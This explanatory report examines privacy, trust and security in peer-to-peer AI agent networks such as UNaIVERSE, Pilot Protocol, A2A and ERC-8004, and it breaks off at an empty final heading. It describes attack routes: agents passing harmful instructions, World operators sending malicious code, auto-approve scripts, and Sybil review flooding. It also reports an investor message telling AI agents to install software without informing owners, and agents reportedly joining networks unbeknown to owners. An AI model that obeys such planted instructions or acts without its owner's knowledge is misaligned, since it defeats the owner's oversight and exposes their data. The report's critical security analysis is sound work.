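A World's rules consist of finite state machines, one for each role. A finite state machine is a list of the states that an agent can be in, together with the actions that move it from one state to another. A simplified version of the student's looks like this:

| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A teacher asks for the student's attention | Ready for a lecture |
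| Ready for a lecture | The student learns from the lecture | Finished learning |
| Finished learning | The student answers the exam | Ready for a lecture |
| Ready for a lecture | The student subscribes to the best student's lesson | Listening to the best student |
| Listening to the best student | The student learns from the lesson | Ready for a lecture |
| Any state except waiting | The teacher disconnects or dismisses the student, or 30 seconds run out | Waiting |

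Most of these actions are inactive until another agent requests them. A request takes effect only if the action is listed for the student's current state, so a teacher can't get exam answers from a student that is still waiting. The opening request must come from an agent with the teacher role, which prevents another student from taking over the class.

These rules were enough to run a class without further instructions from the students' owners. The teacher streamed labelled pictures of handwritten digits, drawing on only 50 training images of each digit, and then set an exam. The best student labelled more pictures for the others to learn from. An untrained agent's error rate fell from 93% to 26% with 90 seconds in the class, and to 14% with 180 seconds.

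A state machine is a limited safety measure because it controls when an agent acts much more than what the agent produces. Generating text is the same action whether the text names a digit or tells another agent to email its owner's files to a stranger. One agent can therefore send another a harmful instruction while both keep to their roles.

Alice's copy of the rules also runs on her computer. In the current version her agent follows them, but the Apache 2.0 licence allows her to change the code, and a dishonest member could run a version that ignores the rules. Other members have some protection because their agents apply their own state machines to incoming requests, so an honest agent wouldn't act on a request that a cheating student sent at the wrong time.

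Rules can also lead an owner to share more than they intended. Another demonstration World helps people interpret their data, and Melacci and colleagues suggest that a doctor might use such a World to get feedback on X-rays. The user's agent searches for "extractors", agents that can describe images, and sends them the pictures. In the demonstration, a new extractor joined partway through, and the user's agent automatically asked it for feedback too. A doctor's agent that followed the same rules could send patients' X-rays to a newcomer the doctor had not decided to trust. The connection would be encrypted and the newcomer's token valid, but the doctor could not tell from either whether the newcomer's owner should have the images.

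### Running a stranger's code

A World sends new members Python code that defines the actions for their roles. The agent adds these actions to itself while it is running, so its owner doesn't have to write or install anything. The same general-purpose agent can attend a class and later join a chatroom, with the right abilities for each.

It also means that Alice's computer runs a program that a stranger wrote. Ordinary Python code can do whatever Alice's user account can do, which usually includes reading her documents, copying saved passwords and sending them over the internet. Web browsers also run strangers' code, but in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the code away from the visitor's files. Neither the technical report nor the README for version 0.1.16 mentions a sandbox for the code that Worlds send. Unless Alice has confirmed that her version has one, it is safest to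 assume that joining a World gives its operator the same access to her machine as installing their software would.

Encryption and tokens don't reduce this risk, because they show only where the code came from. Reading the code once wouldn't be enough either, because the World sends it each time an agent joins. The operator could send harmless code on the first visit and harmful code on the next, or send harmful code to only one member.

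Alice could protect herself by running the agent on a spare computer, or in a virtual machine with no access to her files. That would work well for the digit-recognising network, which needs no private data, but much less well for a personal assistant, which is useful largely because it can read its owner's email and documents. It might be better for Worlds to publish fixed versions of their code that outsiders could review, and for agents to run only those versions.

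Sending code also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Under the platform's rules, Alice is responsible for what her agent does. But if the World's code makes her agent send spam to other members, the messages carry her agent's token, which links them to her even though the operator wrote the code and she may never have seen it. To show that the code caused the spam, she would need a copy of the code her agent received and a record of when it received it.

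### What stays central

The technical report describes a central root server that every UNaIVERSE member depends on, although AI Week's *UNaIVERSE*, a listing for an AI event, describes the Siena spin-off company's model as having "no central servers and no data collection". Nobody can join without an account and tokens from the root server, so the project can refuse to admit someone, or exclude them later by not renewing their agents' tokens. Anyone who distrusts large AI companies still has to trust this much smaller organisation to issue identities fairly.

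The root server does make members more accountable. Melacci and colleagues specify that each agent belongs to the account of a person, company or other legal entity, which is responsible for the agent's actions, so a victim has more information than a bare cryptographic key. How much more depends on how carefully the project checks account holders' identities. The README describes free registration and mentions no identity check. If there is none, a fraudster could register under a false name, or open many accounts to carry out a Sybil attack. Someone who stole Alice's authentication token could probably also run an agent in her name, much as attackers used stolen API keys to access Anthropic's models.

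Finding other members also depends on the centre. The README lists fully decentralised discovery of new peers among the missing features. For now, a person who logs in to the website sees a map of people, agents and Worlds, and can search for one to contact. Owners can hide their agents from other users. The developers seem to be working through their list, since the README for version 0.1.5 of UNaIVERSE also named browser-to-browser communication as missing and the later one does not. People who take part through the website also have to trust the project because it supplies the web page that displays their messages.

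Each World is a smaller centre of control. Its operator decides who may enter, which role they get and what the role allows, and can collect statistics on members' behaviour. This could be a good form of oversight, because the organiser of a small community may understand its members far better than a distant company's safety team, and can write rules to suit them. But the operator has no power outside the World. An agent that one World turns away can apply to another or become a lone wolf, and the report describes no system for Worlds to warn each other. The project can exclude the agent from the whole network, but the program may still run on its owner's computer and act over the ordinary internet.

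Some traffic also passes through relays. Melacci and colleagues state that no server forwards members' messages, but they add in a footnote that some network configurations need a relay. Relays may be needed often, given how many direct connections failed in Trautwein and colleagues' tests of libp2p. A relay's operator can see which machines are in contact.

Even so, the root server holds much less information than a model provider. If a court ordered the project to hand over members' conversations, as Wang ordered OpenAI to do, there would be none on the root server. The court would have to ask individual members, or the operators of Worlds that keep records.

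### The TuringHotel experiment

In March 2026 the Siena group and colleagues in Pisa and Rome published *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment in one such World. They adapted the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a text conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine. In their version, 17 people and 19 AI agents talked in groups and served as both participants and judges. The people were in different places, each using their own device, and the agents were based on four openly available language models.

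A program called the RoomManager put participants into rooms of four and replaced their names with the letters A to D. Each group could talk about anything for three minutes. The RoomManager then prompted each participant, human or AI, to identify which of the others were human, and sent everyone back to wait for another room.

People had an accuracy of 0.721 and the AI agents 0.469. The agents often mistook each other for humans. People had several clues. Human messages averaged 5.3 words, while the agents' were more than three times as long. The agents also sent about 3.5 times as many messages each, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

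These scores are hard to judge because the paper describes the scoring inconsistently. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Each participant judged three others, so there were eight possible answers and random guessing would score 0.125. By that standard, even the AI agents did far better than chance. But the paper also gives a separate accuracy for each language model, which requires counting each judgement about one participant separately. Random guessing would then score 0.5, and the AI agents did slightly worse.

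The paper also reports a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658 for the human judges. In the main text, these figures describe how well the judges identified humans. On that reading, half of the participants whom the judges labelled human were human, and the judges identified about two thirds of the humans. However, the caption of the chart showing these figures treats "AI" as the positive class, meaning the category the judges were trying to identify.

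If the main text is right and the team pooled all the individual judgements, the three figures imply that about 279 of every 1,000 judgements concerned a human. The judges correctly labelled 184 of these as human and missed 95. They also labelled 184 AI agents as human, for a total of 279 mistakes. Answering "AI" every time would also have produced 279 mistakes, and so the same accuracy of 0.721. Finding most of the humans was still useful, but on this reading the judges' accuracy is much less impressive than it looks beside a baseline of 0.125.

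The results are also weak evidence about today's best agents. All four models were small, with about 20 billion parameters at most, and the team gave them generic instructions that didn't mention the test. Thirteen of the 17 people had a background in computing, so other people might do worse at spotting AI agents. If they do, members of a mixed community often won't know whether they are confiding in a person or a program. They can't tell from a token either, because it links an agent to an account, and the account holder may have handed the conversation to a model.

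### Who could read the conversations

Di Maio and colleagues state that the authenticated peer-to-peer network ensured that "no third parties can access the exchange". However, participants sent each message to the RoomManager, which forwarded it to the rest of the room. The RoomManager also sent the conversations to the World node, the program that runs the World. This node stored them in a local database, which the team used to calculate its results.

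The arrangement resembles an ordinary chat service, in which messages pass through an operator that can read and keep them. Recording the conversations was reasonable, since the researchers needed them for the study. The statement about third parties is also defensible if it means people outside the World, since internet providers, members of other Worlds and the root server shouldn't have been able to read anything. But the World's operator could read everything, so a participant would have been wrong to take the statement to mean that only the people in the room could see the messages.

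Other Worlds may have members message each other directly, which the platform supports, instead of choosing a RoomManager as this World did. The operator of such a World would not be in the path of every message, but would still supply code that runs inside the members' agents, where the messages are unencrypted. The operator could add a line to that code that sends back a copy. To rule this out, members would need to inspect the code or confine it.

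Members can also expose each other's messages. Before an agent in the TuringHotel replied, its software passed the whole conversation so far to its model. In the team's published code, the model runs on the same machine as the agent, so no outside AI company receives the text. But the platform doesn't require this, and an agent with a rented model would send everyone's messages to the model's provider. UNaIVERSE tells potential users in *The new Web for Human-AI Agents* that "your data stays on your devices with 100% data ownership". That can be true of files that an agent never shares, but a message leaves its author's device as soon as the agent sends it.

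The experiment showed that people in different places could use the network from their own phones and laptops, alongside AI agents. It did not test the network's security, and the team doesn't report any attempt to intercept messages, forge a token, flood the World with false members or send harmful code to an agent that joined. The case for the platform's privacy therefore rests on its design and the general record of the encryption it uses.

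## Pilot Protocol: what metadata reveals about agents whose messages are encrypted

Pilot Protocol is a network that lets AI agents find each other and exchange encrypted messages. Vulture Labs, a San Francisco company, built it as an overlay network, which has its own addresses and rules but runs on top of the ordinary internet. Pilot doesn't run any models. Owners choose where to run their agent's program and model, and install Pilot's software alongside them.

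Agents on Pilot Protocol can send messages directly from one machine to another, but a central registry issues their addresses, introduces them and keeps a list of which ones trust each other. The registry is a middleman, although the project's README for version 1.2.2 (Pilot Protocol, 2026) says that the network "removes the middleman". Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, used the registry's list to map the links among 626 agents without reading any of their messages.

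### How two agents connect

Calin (2026) sets out the design in *Pilot Protocol*, a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and this version expired in October 2026. The IETF's work in this area was still at an early stage in March, when Yao and Sarker (2026), in *Problem Space Analysis of AI Agent Protocols in IETF*, were trying to identify which problems of agent communication it should take on.

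If Alice's agent wants to contact Bob's, the process is roughly as follows:

1. Pilot's software on each machine contacts the registry, which gives the agent a permanent 48-bit address. The first 16 bits identify a network and the other 32 identify the agent.
2. Each agent has an Ed25519 key pair, a common type of key for signatures, as its identity.
3. Alice's agent sends a trust request with a short written reason. If it can't reach Bob's agent directly, it signs the request and the registry forwards it.
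4. Bob or his agent approves the request. Approval is automatic if both agents had asked to trust each other, or if they already share a private network. The registry records the link.
5. The registry tells each agent the other's internet address. A helper called the beacon gets them through their home routers by hole-punching, or relays their traffic if that fails.
6. The two machines agree on a secret through X25519, an elliptic-curve form of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, and encrypt their messages with the cipher AES-256-GCM.

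By default, strangers can't get an agent's internet address from the registry or message the agent. Once two agents trust each other, either can end their communication by withdrawing its trust.

If the other machine doesn't respond to the key exchange, the software sends messages unencrypted, so an attacker who could block the exchange might be able to read them. This seems to contradict another part of the specification, which requires encryption for any use over the internet. An agent without a saved identity also uses an unsigned key exchange, so an attacker could intercept its messages by impersonating each side to the other.

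In Calin's study, each agent generates its own identity key pair, but in Calin's specification, the agent receives the pair from the registry. This matters because a registry that creates a private key could keep a copy and impersonate the agent, even in a signed exchange.

### What the central services can see

| Service | What it does | What its operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Issues addresses, stores public keys, forwards trust requests and records links | Each agent's internet address and contacts, when links begin and end, and the text of forwarded requests |
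| Beacon | Tells machines their public addresses, coordinates hole-punching and relays traffic | Which agents are trying to connect and, for relayed traffic, its size and timing |
| Name server | Converts an agent's name into its address | Which names an agent looks up |

In practice, one company could see almost all of this. According to the README, the registry and beacon share a default server, and the registry also looks up names. Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol Agent Skill*, a file of instructions for agents, still listed the separate name server as unavailable in April 2026.

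Agents' trust requests include written reasons for wanting to connect. Pilot Protocol's *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot* quotes some of these reasons, such as a code reviewer looking for agents that run tests. If the quotations are real, the company could read at least some of what the agents wrote, contrary to the statement at the start of Calin's study that nobody outside the conversations can read a word the agents exchange. The specification requires forwarded requests to be signed, but it does not require encryption that would hide them from the registry.

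An internet provider along the route can also read the sender's agent number, which is left unencrypted in every encrypted packet. The number stays the same when a laptop running the agent moves from home to a hotel, so someone able to watch both connections could tell that the same agent was using them.

In February 2026, a public dashboard showed part of the registry's data: every registered agent's Pilot address, whether it was online, and its tags, which are labels that owners or agents choose to describe what the agent can do. A "private" agent, which strangers couldn't contact, could therefore still appear on a public list.

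Calin acknowledges that the registry is a trusted third party. Someone who broke into it could collect the members' metadata, direct a connection to the wrong machine or replace an agent's public key with their own. Pilot can use copies of the registry to keep working if one server fails, but the copies don't spread the trust among independent operators.

### A map of 626 agents

Calin collected the study's data from the registry on 11 February 2026. Excluding 401 links from agents to themselves, the data contained 1,567 links between different agents.

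An agent's degree is the number of links it has. Each link joins two agents, so the mean degree is 2 × 1,567 ÷ 626 = 5.01. The company's article gives 6.3, but that figure includes the self-links and counts each of them twice. The best-connected agent had a degree of 39 by the registry's count, and the most common degree was 3.

Calin also looked at connected groups, in which every agent can reach every other by following links. The largest had 412 agents, or 65.8% of the total, and the second largest had 36. Another 66 agents had no links to other agents, and the remaining 112 were in smaller groups. If each agent passed a malicious instruction to all its contacts, an instruction that started in the largest group could reach all 412 agents in it.

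The clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's contacts are also linked to each other. Suppose Alice's agent has four contacts, which make six possible pairs. If three of those pairs are linked, the agent's coefficient is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Calin's average over all 626 agents was 0.373. If the links had been random, two contacts of the same agent would be no more likely to be linked than any other two agents, so the expected average would be about 5.01 ÷ 626 = 0.008. The measured average was about 47 times as high, which means that many of the agents were in tightly connected clusters.

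The tags also suggest what the agents are for. Of the 626 agents, 362 had at least one tag. The most common tags were "analytics", with 72 agents, and "writing", with 43. Calin counted 78 agents in a wellness and lifestyle group and 74 in a careers group. Nobody checks the tags, so a fraudster could tag an agent as a recipe helper.

Together, tags and links can reveal private matters. Someone who saw that Alice's agent had linked to agents tagged "resume-review" and "interview-prep" might guess that Alice was looking for a job. They would still have to connect the agent to Alice, but the registry has the agent's internet address and may have an email address she gave in case she needed to replace her key.

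### Did the agents join by themselves?

Calin claims that most of the agents discovered, installed and joined Pilot without human direction. They were mainly copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers. If so, people who want to oversee agents can't assume that an owner chose the networks their agent uses, or even knows about them.

The registry's data can't establish this, because an agent or its owner decides to install Pilot before the agent first contacts the registry. Calin also says that people set up a minority of the agents by hand for testing or research, and that these look the same in the data as the others. If so, the data can't show that they were a minority. Calin works for Vulture Labs, which runs the network, and discloses this conflict of interest.

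Several of the patterns would also appear if people had used scripts to register agents in batches:

- **Self-links.** About 64% of the agents had a link to themselves. Calin suggests that an onboarding script might have linked each agent to a list that included its own address. The company's article says that agents worked out for themselves that this was a useful way to test their connection, but offers no evidence.
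- **Neighbouring addresses.** The registry issues addresses in order, and agents often had links to others that joined at about the same time. Three of the ten best-connected agents had the consecutive numbers 999, 1,000 and 1,001. One person may have set them up together.
- **Constant availability.** All 626 agents were online, which would be surprising for a collection of home laptops but normal for programs on rented servers.

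The last pattern may simply result from the registry removing inactive agents. Address numbers had reached at least 1,001 but only 626 agents were registered, so at least 375 numbers were not in use. Vulture Labs' instructions mention agents registering again after a timeout, which suggests that the registry removes agents that stop responding. If it did this in February, every agent still on its list would have been online.

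High clustering is also weaker evidence than it seems that agents choose their contacts. A script could produce it by linking each new agent to the two that registered just before it. Apart from those at the ends of the sequence, every agent would be linked to the two before it and the two after. Three of the six pairs among these four contacts would also be linked, giving a clustering coefficient of 0.5, which is higher than the one in Calin's study. This script wouldn't produce the hubs or the separate groups, so it can't be the whole explanation, but comparing the network with a random one is still a poor way to rule out automation.

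Calin also takes the registry's 149,170 requests, about 238 per agent, as a sign of active participation. But each agent's software sends the registry a routine signal every 30 seconds, which would add up to 238 requests in just under two hours even if the agent did nothing else. Calin doesn't give the registry's uptime, so the total is weak evidence of activity.

The installation figures are also inconclusive. According to the company's article, agents began installing Pilot in mid-January after finding it on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills (files that show an agent how to use a tool). One listing there, Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol*, dates from 8 February, three days before the snapshot, and had only 80 recorded installs by about June. But there is a second listing under a slightly different name, and agents can also install Pilot without ClawHub.

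The phrase "without human intervention" can also overstate how independently an agent acted. In Pilot Protocol's *Build an OpenClaw Agent That Self-Organizes on Pilot*, a person installs the software and builds an agent, which then joins the network "without human intervention". The agent may well choose its own contacts, but only within a network its owner chose. Logs from a random sample of the agents' machines, including the instructions their owners gave them, would be much better evidence of what the agents decided for themselves than the registry's map.

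### Later growth and automatic approval

By July 2026 the company, by then also called Pilot Protocol, claimed to have about 250,000 agents and two billion requests a day. It said most of the agents had joined without their owners' knowledge. *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own* (Beyatte, 2026) repeats the number of agents, but there appears to be no independent count. Two billion requests would be 8,000 per agent per day. If agents still send the signal every 30 seconds, it would account for 2,880 of these.

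The company's chief executive, Razvan Roman, said it had never marketed Pilot to anyone. But the skill file on ClawHub encourages agents to recommend the network to other agents. Version One Ventures, the lead investor, ended its funding announcement with an installation command addressed to any AI agents reading it, and told them they needn't inform their owners. The project also maintains a program that copies its skill file into the folders of other agent tools, according to Pilot Protocol's October 2026 list of its software. An agent that finds the file there may appear to have discovered Pilot by itself.

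Once connected, an agent may approve every trust request it receives. Pilot Protocol's *Integration*, part of the project's documentation, includes a script that does this on a timer. The April 2026 version of the skill file also accepts every task that other agents send. If Alice's agent followed it, any stranger could request trust, wait a few minutes and then give the agent work. Separate instructions from Vulture Labs tell agents to refuse dangerous tasks, but the script has no such check.

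These scripts show that a "trust" link needn't involve any judgement about the other agent. They may be newer than the study, though, so they aren't evidence of how the February agents formed their links.

Automated security reviews flagged the problem but reached different verdicts. In April, ClawHub's *Pilot Protocol* (2026) rated an earlier version of the skill suspicious, with medium confidence, mainly because its installer runs code from the company's website and sets up a permanent background service. In May, a scan by the security service VirusTotal gave version 2.0.0 a "Pass", but the explanation on the same page, ClawHub's *Pilot Protocol* (2026), describes the script as effectively "a remote-control backdoor" and compares the requests to recruit other agents to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Both reviews examined files and descriptions without running the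 network, and no independent audit by human experts appears to be public.

### Using the links in an investigation

The registry's records could be useful after something goes wrong. Suppose Bob discovers that another agent has tricked his into sending it a password. The company could look up the culprit's contacts and warn their owners, starting with any hubs that could pass the attack on to many others. The registry's specification includes a timestamped log of recent registrations and changes in trust, which could show which agent linked to the culprit first. The company could also remove the culprit from the registry, although agents that already knew its internet address might be able to stay in contact.

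None of this requires reading anyone's messages, so this oversight is less intrusive than the monitoring Anthropic carried out during the espionage campaign. Anthropic, however, could see the instructions behind the attacks. Pilot's map records only which agents have agreed to trust each other, so it doesn't show whether they have ever exchanged a message. Traffic data would show that, but not what the messages said.

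An agent with 39 contacts might be a help desk, a spammer or a researcher's test program. The best-connected agent in the study had no tags. Calin suggests it might be a broker or coordinator, but the data can't confirm this. The README advertises a public demonstration agent that accepts every request within seconds. If a criminal's agent connected to it, every other agent that had connected would be two links away from the criminal's.

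So the map is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to warn or question, but a bad one for banning an agent. An investigator would need the message from one of the participants, or a record of what an agent did afterwards, to find out whether an exchange was harmful. Bob can supply the message that tricked his agent, but if two agents cooperate in a crime, both owners may be unwilling to supply anything.

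### Ways to hide metadata

Three techniques can hide some of this information, and each has a cost.

**Onion routing** hides who is in contact with whom by sending a message through several relays. Alice's agent wraps a message for Bob's agent in three layers of encryption, one for each relay. The first relay removes its layer and finds the address of the second, which does the same and finds the third. The first relay knows Alice's address and the third knows Bob's, but no relay knows both. Tor, the best-known network of this kind, usually works this way. Relaying adds delay, and someone has to provide the relays and pay for the extra traffic. An observer who can watch both ends may still match the packets by their timing. Pilot couldn't simply send its packets through Tor, because Pilot uses UDP, a basic method of sending packets that Tor doesn't carry.

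**Mixing** makes that matching harder. A relay called a mix collects messages from many senders, changes their order and sends them on after a delay. David Chaum proposed the idea in 1981 for email, where a wait of several minutes is often acceptable. Mixing would suit an agent sending a report overnight, but not two agents negotiating a price over 50 short messages. It also needs many agents to be sending messages at around the same time. If only three agents send something in a given minute, an observer has only three possible senders to consider, however well the mix shuffles their messages.

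**Padding** adds meaningless data to make messages the same size. Agents can also send dummy messages to hide when they are really communicating. Suppose Alice's agent has five contacts, about the average in Calin's study, and sends each of them one 1,500-byte packet every second. An observer can no longer tell which packets carry real messages, but the agent sends about 650 megabytes a day even if it has nothing to communicate. A 10-megabyte file would also take almost two hours to send, because each packet in Pilot's format has room for only 1,402 bytes of content. Schemes that send less extra data reveal more, which is why padding only weakened the attack that McDonald and Bar Or tested on language models.

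Even all three together wouldn't hide the links between agents from Pilot's registry, because agents report those links to it. The registry uses them to decide who may learn a private agent's internet address. Agents could instead keep their own contact lists and give each contact a signed pass to show when connecting. The company would then have no record of the links to leak or hand to a court, but it also couldn't warn a fraudster's contacts.

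Calin proposes a more modest measure: adding random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one agent. This would protect members from people who read the statistics, but not from the company, which would still have the exact records and could use them to help an investigation. This may be a good compromise for members who trust the company more than they trust strangers, but the README presents Pilot as a way to avoid having to trust a platform in the middle.

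## Finding and checking unknown agents without a central authority

Pilot's agents find each other through a registry that one company runs. Peer-to-peer networks have long been able to find an agent without a central registry if the searcher knows exactly which agent to look for, but someone with a task often doesn't know that. For example, Alice's agent may need another agent to translate a Portuguese contract by tonight without keeping a copy, and may not know of one that does this. It has to search by what agents claim they can do, and then decide which claims to believe.

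### Looking up a known agent

A distributed hash table is a directory that the members of a network store in pieces. Each entry has a key, and a hash function turns every key and every member's identifier into a number. In Kademlia, a widely used design, the members whose numbers are closest to the key's number store the entry. A program measures the distance between two numbers by comparing them in binary, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key's number is 1011 and the members' numbers are 1010, 1100 and 0011. The distances are 0001, 0111 and 1000, or 1, 7 and 8 in decimal, so member 1010 stores the entry.

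To find the entry, a searcher asks the closest members it knows, which reply with members that are closer. Each round roughly halves the remaining distance, so a search of a network with a million members takes about 20 rounds.

Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, built a network for agents this way before language-model agents became common. Rahmani, Minarsch and Ward (2021), in *Peer-to-peer Autonomous Agent Communication Network*, describe how it delivers a message:

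1. Each agent's address is a hash of its public key.
2. The agent chooses a member of the network as its contact and signs that member's identifier. The contact then records in the table that it represents the agent.
3. To send a message, Alice's agent passes it to its own contact, which looks up the address of Bob's agent and finds Bob's contact.
4. Alice's contact checks the signature from Bob's agent and sends the message directly to Bob's contact, which delivers it.

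Several thousand agents were using the network in 2021. An agent's owner can run their own contact or use someone else's, but someone else's contact can read the agent's messages unless the agents exchanging them add a second layer of encryption.

Fetch.ai's table can locate an agent whose address the sender already has, but it can't be used to search for agents by service, such as translation. Hash functions are designed to scatter similar inputs, so "contract translation" and "translating contracts" produce unrelated numbers. Rahmani and colleagues considered adding agents' types to the table to allow simple searches, but warned that people could misuse this feature because nobody can independently verify an agent's type.

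### How agents find each other today

The best-known protocol for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing its skills, its network addresses and how to log in. The card sits at a fixed path on the owner's web domain (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Alice's agent can fetch a translation firm's card and start work if it knows the firm's domain name. Otherwise, it needs a directory or a recommendation.

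Agents using the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source rival, also publish descriptions at a fixed path, but search services can collect these by visiting known domains, and owners can submit their own. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues note in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (2026) that each search service keeps its own index and that the protocol doesn't define a way to combine them. ANP's identifiers are formally decentralised, but an open Community Group hosted by W3C, the web's main standards body, describes them as web-anchored. An agent checks an identifier by fetching a document from a website, so the check still depends on the domain name system.

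Cisco operates a directory that uses a distributed hash table. Owners label their agents with skills from a fixed list of more than 100, and each skill serves as a search key. The fixed list makes exact lookup useful, but the owner of an agent that translates Portuguese contracts overnight has to choose the nearest label. A2A, ANP and Cisco's directory also use different formats to describe agents. Jimenez and colleagues found no standard way to discover an agent by capability alone.

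The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is unlikely to produce a standard for finding and checking unknown agents soon. At a July 2026 meeting on agent discovery, Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and Eric Rescorla called it implausible, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Another participant, Usama Sardar, objected to leaving trust out of the work, since some discovered agents may be malicious. The charter approved in October, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), covers narrower requests, such as listing all the agents in a shop or at a known organisation. It excludes ranking agents by capability, searching the wider internet and evaluating trust.

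### Searching by meaning

Researchers have made some progress on the problem that the IETF set aside. *SemDHT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The system divides the space of possible embeddings into 16 cells, gives each description short codes for its position within the nearest cells, and turns the cells and codes into exact keys. With two cells and two codes in each, a provider publishes its description under six keys, two for the cells and four for the codes. Alice's agent converts its request into keys in the same way and finds the providers whose keys match.

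The team tested this on descriptions of 39,529 online services that agents could use. With 32 lookups per request, the method found 95.5% of the ten closest matches. In a related test, searching by exact name found 6.5%. The keys don't narrow the search much, though. On a larger set padded with AI-written variations, finding 95% of the best matches required retrieving about 73% of all the compatible descriptions, which the searcher's software then had to rank. The members that store the entries can probably also work out roughly what Alice wants, because everyone uses the same method to turn text into keys.

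A provider could try to attract more business by publishing under popular keys that don't fit its description. To prevent this, a committee recomputes the keys and signs the permitted set. Dishonest members can't approve false keys if there are fewer of them than the number of signatures required. But somebody has to choose the committee, so the design divides central authority without removing it. The certificate also shows only that the keys match the description, so a clinic with no qualified doctors could get a valid certificate for its booking service.

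### Descriptions that expire

Wang and colleagues, mostly at universities in Shenzhen and Xiamen, propose a design for networks of personal agents that addresses what happens next. Three of them also worked on SemDHT.

In this design, each agent publishes a signed capability descriptor. It contains the agent's identifier and network addresses, the task it offers, policy tags such as "no-logs" (a promise not to keep records), a creation time, and a lifetime, often only seconds. A personal agent can stay online but become unable to do a task, for example because its laptop's battery is low or its owner has withdrawn a permission. If the agent doesn't renew its descriptor, other agents stop considering it, so nobody has to report the problem.

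The signature prevents others from altering the descriptor, but the agent can still put false information in it. Because descriptors are public, they contain only broad information. Details of an agent's tools and private data stay on the owner's machine until the two agents have an encrypted connection and agree on a task.

When Alice's agent searches, the software first removes any descriptor that has expired, has an invalid signature or breaks one of her requirements. It then scores the others:

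U = λₛ × similarity + λ_q × quality + λₜ × trust − λ_c × cost

The λ values are weights that the searcher chooses. Suppose Alice's agent uses 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and three translators pass the first stage:

| Translator | Similarity | Quality | Trust | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Carol's agent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Mallory's agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

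For Bob's agent, the sum is 0.40 + 0.14 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.68. Mallory's agent wins, but its similarity and quality scores depend on its own description. If the honest values were 0.5 and 0.4, it would score 0.44 and come last. Only the trust value is based on other people's experience. With these weights, trust can add at most 0.2 to the score, while similarity and quality together can add 0.7.

*Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the physics laboratory CERN. The system multiplies the main terms of its score, so failing a policy check reduces the whole score to zero. A central orchestrator assigns the work and updates each agent's reputation afterwards. A peer-to-peer searcher has no orchestrator, so it has to do more checking itself.

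### Three levels of checking

The Shenzhen and Xiamen design treats a high score only as a reason to consider an agent. The two agents first agree on a contract that sets the scope, budget, deadline and level of checking, which depends on how much harm the task could do:

- **Reputation** is enough for low-risk work, such as summarising a public web page. Alice's agent relies on its own experience or on shared records of how other jobs went.
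- **Small test tasks**, known as canaries, come before medium-risk work. Alice's agent might send a paragraph that she already has a good translation of. If the translator fails, her agent tries the next one on its shortlist.
- **Hardware or log evidence** is necessary for work that involves private data or can't be undone. The other agent might provide attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about the software it is running, along with signed logs of the tools it used.

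The agent doing the work also needs protection, because a stranger's task could contain harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues propose running each task in a sandbox that can reach only the files and network addresses the contract allows.

Test tasks work best when the answer is easy to check. Alice can compare an agent's translation of a paragraph with a good translation, but it is much harder to test in advance whether the agent will keep her contract confidential.

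### One attacker, many agents

The reputation level assumes that many good reviews come from many satisfied users. A Sybil attack breaks this assumption because one party controls many of the apparent users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. Another agent checking its reputation would see what looks like a popular service with many independent supporters, and the false reviews would make any genuine warning hard to notice.

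John Douceur, who described the Sybil attack in 2002, argued that a network can't fully prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A network can still make the attack harder to carry out or limit what it achieves.

Agent registries can fill with placeholders when identities are easy to create, as has happened with ERC-8004. This is a standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent or review someone else's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

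The reviews were worse. The team flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for coordinated behaviour typical of a Sybil attack. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had no reviews. Some flagged accounts may belong to legitimate automated services, but someone looking for an agent couldn't easily tell which. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

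A single review can sometimes distort an agent's score. ERC-8004 accepts almost any number as a rating, and its standard summary is an average. If an agent has 99 ratings that average 90, they add up to 8,910, so one rating of −8,910 reduces the average to zero. A fixed scale would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a flood of false reviews within the scale. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one maximum rating would lift the median rated agent above 90 on each blockchain. The standard warns users to choose whose reviews to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help with this didn't exist yet.

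*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests looking for false identities through their metadata and behaviour, as online marketplaces do. This could catch careless attackers, but it requires someone to see metadata from much of the network. Onion routing, mixing and padding would hide the patterns that reveal a Sybil attack.

### Testing the checks in a simulation

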